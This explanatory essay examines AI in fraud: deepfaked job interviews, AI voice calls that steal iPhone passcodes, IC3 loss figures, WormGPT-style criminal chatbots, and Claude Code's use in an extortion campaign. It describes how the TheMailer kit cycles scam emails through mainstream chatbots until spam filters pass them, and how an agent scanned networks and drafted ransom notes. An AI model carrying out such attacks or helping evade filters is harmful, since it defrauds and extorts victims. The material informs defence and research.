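On 28 June 2022, the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes and stolen personal details to apply for remote jobs, hoping to gain access to data such as customer records and company databases, as WilmerHale's *FBI Warns That Scammers Are Using Deepfakes to Apply for Sensitive Jobs* (2022) reports. Cluley covered the warning the next day in *Deepfaking crooks seek remote-working jobs to gain access to sensitive data*. He repeated the FBI's signs of a fake, which were lips that don't match the words, and coughs or sneezes that the interviewer can hear but not see, and its advice to report such applicants to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). He added only the remark "Gesundheit!" and a link to an episode from 2020.

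In that episode, he introduced Avatarify, a free program for live face swaps, and played a demonstration of a fake Elon Musk joining a Zoom call by mistake. The guest, Maria Varmazis, said it wouldn't convince anybody. Cluley agreed that it was easy to spot and couldn't do voices, but expected developers to fix that in time. He said people with bad connections are used to poor video, and that a face in a large meeting is small and blurry anyway. He also recalled a gang in France who stole €80 million by posing as the defence minister on video calls, using a stage set they had built, dim lighting and a silicone mask. "Nowadays, they could do all of that with software," he said.

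By May 2026, Cluley had a guest who had applied for a job with the face of a man who doesn't exist. Jake Moore of ESET explained in *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired* how he did it with the chief executive's permission but without the interviewers' knowledge. Moore prepared a CV, a passport and a story about 14 years as a teacher. He used his own voice and fed the altered video into Microsoft Teams through a virtual camera. After two people interviewed him, he was asked to prepare a presentation, which he had ChatGPT produce in the company's colours. After a second interview of about 45 minutes, the company offered him the job at £38,000 a year.

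The software had improved. Moore said that when he first tried face swaps, a couple of years earlier, they "just looked so fake". In 2025, a hand in front of his face could still make the program show his real face. The newer version froze on an earlier image instead, which looked like a bad connection. Because the picture was now so sharp, he lowered the resolution and blurred the background to make the interviewers blame any fault on the video call. Cluley had predicted in 2020 that people would excuse faults in this way.

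Moore attributed his success mostly to trust. He said interviewers don't expect a fake and overlook a strange movement if the candidate's story makes sense. His CV was believable, and the three people he met over the two interviews had no reason to check whether the face was real. The deception involved little urgency or affection. When his colleague said he was unimpressed, Moore spent five months preparing to apply as a woman, with a different voice as well. He got a few interviews but wouldn't tell Cluley how they ended because he was saving that for his conference talks.

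His employer also sponsored the episode, and one success at one company doesn't show how often the trick works. The experiment didn't test every check an employer might make. NetSec.news' *FBI Warns Employers About Use of Deepfakes to Land Remote Working Positions* says that in 2022 background checks had exposed some applicants who were using other people's details. Moore had a forged passport ready, but he didn't say whether anyone examined it, and he turned the job down before he had to start work. His experiment is good evidence that a video interview can't establish who somebody is, but weaker evidence that a fake applicant could get through the whole hiring process.

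Cluley asked whether Zoom, Teams and Google Meet were doing enough. He suggested that they could detect virtual cameras, though he admitted that criminals might get around this. Moore knew of a company that already blocks virtual cameras, but he also thought someone would find a way past the block. He preferred to verify people's identities, ideally by meeting them or paying someone in their country to do so.

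Cluley then raised the opposite danger, that nervous employers would reject genuine applicants because of an unfamiliar accent, poor lighting or a cheap webcam. Moore replied that he would arrange to meet such applicants in person. Meeting a promising candidate is much fairer than guessing from the picture when an employer has doubts, and it costs little compared with a year's salary.

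## AI-written phishing and chatbots sold to criminals

Many of the frauds Cluley covers need only written messages, sometimes sent over weeks, in a language and tone the victim trusts, without a cloned voice or fake face. In an April 2026 article for Fortra, Cluley argued that AI is changing "the economics of fraud". Such scams used to require skilled people who were fluent in the target's language, knew the local culture and had time for long conversations. Now, he wrote, criminals can run them automatically, at scale and for "negligible cost".

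The argument applies best to romance baiting, also called pig butchering, in which a criminal contacts someone by text, social media or dating app, builds their trust over weeks or months, and then steers them to a fake trading platform. Most of the work is conversation, so a gang could save much of its labour by automating it. Cluley added that AI and cryptocurrency make a "particularly poisonous cocktail", because AI makes the first approach more believable and cryptocurrency makes the theft harder to reverse.

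### Ten cents a call

A fraud that Cluley's podcast covered that September gives some idea of what a scam costs to run, which he doesn't mention in his article. The summary of episode 483 on Smashing Security's site describes someone whose iPhone has been stolen. A day later they get a text, apparently from Apple, saying the phone has been found. Then they get a call from "Alice from Apple Support", an AI voice, supposedly to help them recover it.

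According to Paubox's *Stolen iPhones unlocked by AI callers posing as Apple*, criminals use calls that cost about ten cents each, in which an AI voice tells the owner of a stolen iPhone that someone took it to an Apple store, where staff kept it. The voice asks for the passcode as proof of ownership, then directs the owner to a phishing page for the remaining details. The criminals can then read the owner's data, wipe the phone, remove it from Apple's Find My service and sell it.

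Investigators recovered records of 200 calls made between August 2025 and May 2026, which would have cost about $20. No human caller would work for that, so the case supports Cluley's point about cost. It is weaker evidence of scale. The records may be incomplete, but every call also depended on someone stealing an iPhone, which AI can't do. TechRadar's *New 'AnonyMous' phishing campaign targets iPhone users with fake AI Apple support* describes what is probably the same operation, a phishing kit that criminals have used since 2024. The kit exploits the contact details that owners enter in Lost Mode so that a finder can return the phone, and it relies on more than 500 web domains.

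### The FBI's count of AI fraud

The Fortra article summarised IC3's report for 2025, the first to include a section on AI-enabled crime. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| IC3 complaints, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybercrime | Just over 1 million | Almost $21 billion | About $21,000 |
| Involving cryptocurrency | 181,565 | Over $11.3 billion | About $62,000 |
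| Involving AI | 22,364 | Over $893 million | About $40,000 |

AI therefore figured in about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses. Cluley wrote that AI and cryptocurrency "dominate the headlines", but cryptocurrency losses were more than twelve times as large as AI losses.

For business email compromise (BEC), the share was smaller still. Businesses reported over $30 million in BEC losses that they said had a confirmed AI element, about 1 percent of the more than $3 billion in total BEC losses. Cluley wrote that it would take a brave person to doubt that the AI-related figure will grow. He is probably right, but he did not mention the total.

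These shares may well be too low. IC3 depends on what victims report, and an accounts clerk who pays a fake invoice usually doesn't know whether a person or software wrote the email. The better the software writes, the less reason the clerk has to suspect it. Some victims don't even know they are being defrauded. The FBI's Operation Level Up finds people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them, and 78 percent of those it contacted in 2025 were unaware of the fraud.

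People also wrongly blame AI. A company may prefer that explanation, as Cluley suspected in the Hong Kong case, and a victim may blame AI for pictures that someone made in Photoshop.

Even a correct label doesn't show that AI caused the loss. If a gang uses a chatbot to translate messages that a bilingual member would otherwise have translated, the victim loses the same amount and the gang saves on wages. The high average loss in AI complaints may mean that AI makes scams more damaging, or only that people notice AI more often in investment fraud, where losses were already high. Working out what AI added would require comparing similar frauds with and without it, and a count of complaints doesn't allow that comparison. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm AI has done.

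### How well AI writes phishing

On 31 July 2026, Graham Cluley listed another Fortra article, whose headline included "AI Is supercharging phishing attacks". Tests of how many people fall for AI-written emails give that claim some support.

Adaptive Security's *How AI is used in phishing attacks*, an article by a company that sells protection against them, cites a click rate of 54 percent for AI-written emails aimed at particular people, against 12 percent for generic emails. The two kinds of email differ in tailoring as well as in the use of AI. A person who researched each target would presumably also do better than a generic email, so much of the gap may come from the tailoring. AI contributes by making tailoring cheap, which is Cluley's economic argument.

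Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, made a fairer comparison by testing AI against skilled human testers. *AI phishing kits now outperform elite human hackers*, an anonymous article from Security Careers Help, gives the results. In 2023, the AI's attempts failed 31 percent more often than the humans'. By November 2024 the gap was 10 percent, and in March 2025 the AI had a 24 percent higher success rate. The 24 percent is relative, so if the human testers had fooled 4 employees in every 100, the AI would have fooled about 5.

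The trend matters more than the size of the lead. Few real criminals write as well as professional testers, so a weak writer has much more to gain from AI than these numbers indicate. But Hoxhunt has a product to sell, and employees who regularly receive its test emails may not react like other people.

It is harder to establish how much real phishing AI writes. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company, saw a 1,380 percent rise in device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. In these attacks, the victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly signs in the criminal's device. Huntress found no two identical messages across hundreds of incidents and took this as a sign of generative AI. That is a reasonable guess, but software that fills in a template with names and details can also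 make every message different. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of attacks Huntress started from. Much of the growth came from subscription services that supply criminals with the whole attack, and AI is only one part of it.

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats in the second quarter of 2026, but the monthly count fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). One quarter is too short to show a trend, and criminals who write better emails may need to send fewer. Still, there was apparently no surge of the kind one might expect if AI were making phishing much cheaper, perhaps because sending the emails was already almost free.

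Criminals also still depend on things that AI doesn't supply, such as servers and websites. In early March 2026, Microsoft disrupted the ones behind Tycoon2FA, a phishing service. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the service's traffic fell 92 percent, from 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. That traffic was a tiny part of all phishing, and some of the customers may have moved to other services. But the operation badly hurt Tycoon2FA, and nobody had to decide whether AI had written the emails for it to work.

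A study by Wei Hao and others, quoted by Cloudflare, found that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. Bad spelling is therefore a poor test for phishing. The more useful checks in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* still work, such as whether the sender's address and the link belong to the organisation they claim to come from. Similarly, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expect AI to speed up and amplify existing threats more than create new kinds, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026).

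### Geoff White and the fake book club

The July 2026 episode *Remote-control rickshaws and rogue book marketers* includes a good example of emails tailored to their target with little effort. The guest, Geoff White, has written three books and makes a podcast about cybercrime. He said self-described book-marketing experts had been emailing him for months. They told him what his books were about, often in words close to his own blurb, and warned that he was missing a huge audience. White thought the emails were "clearly AI-generated", partly because "nobody writes that much".

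When White replied to one message, the sender offered a market analysis for $500, to be followed by a marketing campaign for thousands. White expected the analysis to be whatever ChatGPT said about his book. He avoided calling all of this fraud, since some of the senders may provide a real service, even if it is bad and overpriced.

Then "Robert" wrote, claiming to run the London Wine and Dine Book Club. He offered to let White talk about his book to thousands of members on Zoom for $300. White found the real club, whose organiser is also called Robert, and learned that the real Robert had never sent the emails. White then tried to get the impostor to hold the meeting before taking payment, so that White could invite the real Robert and his members. The impostor insisted on payment first. White kept saying the payment wouldn't go through, and collected details of five bank accounts and other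 payment methods, which he planned to report to the banks.

White, who earns perhaps 50p to 70p on a paperback, couldn't understand why anyone would target authors. Cluley's argument from April offers an explanation, though neither man mentioned it. A scam that needs a person to read about each author and write to them has to aim at people with money, but software can do that work for next to nothing, so even poor targets are worth a try. Automation may also explain why the scammers chose White, who writes about organised crime and fraud. The marketing emails described his books correctly, but apparently nobody considered that their author might recognise a scam.

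White called the fraud an advance-fee scam, a type he said was hundreds of years old. Only the writing was new, and he had no proof beyond its style that AI was involved. His plan to report the bank accounts seems more promising than wasting the scammer's time, because a chatbot can write another flattering email in seconds but can't open a bank account.

Cluley added little to the story beyond comparing the $500 analysis to Amazon's list of books "you might also like" and offering to link to White's appeal for contacts at the banks.

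### WormGPT and its successors

Other criminals have tried to make money by selling scammers malicious chatbots, which are marketed as willing to write scam messages or harmful code. The first to become famous was WormGPT, which went on sale in June 2023. Loeb & Loeb's *Cybercriminals now touting criminal artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes an advert in which the seller promised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff".

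According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, WormGPT's creator took GPT-J, a free language model that anyone with a powerful enough computer could run, and trained it further on malware, phishing templates and stolen business emails. Customers paid between $70 and $5,600, depending on the version and level of access. Trustwave's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* dates the project to March 2021, so the idea may be older than ChatGPT.

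The business lasted about two months. The journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator as a 23-year-old Portuguese man, who then shut it down, complaining about the attention.

WormGPT's best-known rival was FraudGPT. Its seller claimed that it could "create undetectable malware", but published a video that showed it only writing a scam email, which is easier. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* puts the monthly price at $90 to $200 for FraudGPT and €100 for the first version of WormGPT. It also reports that Trustwave compared the output of such products with a legitimate chatbot's, and it questions whether the criminal versions were worth buying.

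Criminals had doubts too. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a Sophos study of discussions on four criminal forums, reports several imitators, including EvilGPT, DarkGPT and XXXGPT, and complaints that some of these were scams. The complaints aren't proof, since rival sellers have good reason to make such accusations. But selling fake chatbots to fraudsters is an attractive fraud, because a buyer who pays anonymously for an illegal product can hardly ask for a refund.

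Criminal chatbots kept appearing under new names. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* lists GhostGPT and DarkestGPT among the later ones, and in 2025 Scientific American reported on Xanthorox, which anyone could subscribe to, according to the article's headline. The steady supply shows that sellers expect demand, but not that the products work well, and some may be existing models that have been renamed.

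Cluley has apparently said little about these chatbots. Theriault discussed WormGPT on Smashing Security in July 2023, in *Nudes leak at the plastic surgery, Mali mail mix-up, and WormGPT*. She asked whether it meant the return of "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who use tools that other people wrote, but her question doesn't show what Cluley thought.

### Criminals who use ordinary AI tools

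In September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, Cluley said in *How hackers turned AI into their new henchman* that there had been many predictions about AI and cybercrime, but hard proof that AI had changed much "has not been so obvious". He was agreeing with Stockley, his guest that week, who then argued that such evidence had just appeared.

Stockley discussed ransomware, in which criminals break into an organisation and demand money to unlock its computers or keep its data private. He said the average payment in the second quarter of 2025 was $1.13 million, yet the worst month on record had only 1,013 known attacks. He attributed the low number to a lack of workers, because each victim's network is different and somebody has to explore it, find the valuable data and negotiate, which can take months. Cluley joked that there was "a cybercrime skills shortage".

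Stockley argued that a chatbot that writes emails doesn't solve this problem, but an AI agent that carries out tasks might. He described an August 2025 Anthropic report about a criminal who had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code. The tool scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the victims' networks and picked out the most valuable stolen data. It also wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's finances and the regulations the victim might have broken. The victims included defence contractors and healthcare providers, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

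Cluley was most struck by the analysis of the stolen files, which would be "a big job" for a human. Stockley made the claims about the case's importance, including the suggestion that August 2025 might be one of the most consequential months in the history of cybersecurity.

The criminal used a commercial product that was far better than a modified free model like WormGPT. Anthropic's report is better evidence than a forum advert, because the company could see what the customer did with its tool. But an AI company can report only the misuse it detects, and one case doesn't show how common such attacks are. Stockley acknowledged that Claude Code had not run the whole attack, but predicted that full automation was only a small step away. Less than a year later, the Smashing Security episode *JadePuffer* covered what it presented as a ransomware attack that an AI had run by itself. The episode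 also covered a 15-year-old who had used a chatbot to cancel nearly 47,000 subscriptions.

*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit for criminals. It uses six existing chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, rather than its own. The kit tests each scam email against spam filters and has it rewritten until it gets through, though the recipient still has to believe the email. It also removes telltale signs of machine writing, so the long-windedness that gave away White's correspondents may soon stop helping people spot scams.

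When a criminal tool relies on mainstream chatbots, the AI companies can watch for misuse and close accounts. WormGPT's customers had no such company monitoring them. But a kit that works with six chatbots can presumably keep working after losing access to one, so a ban by one company may achieve little unless the others act too.
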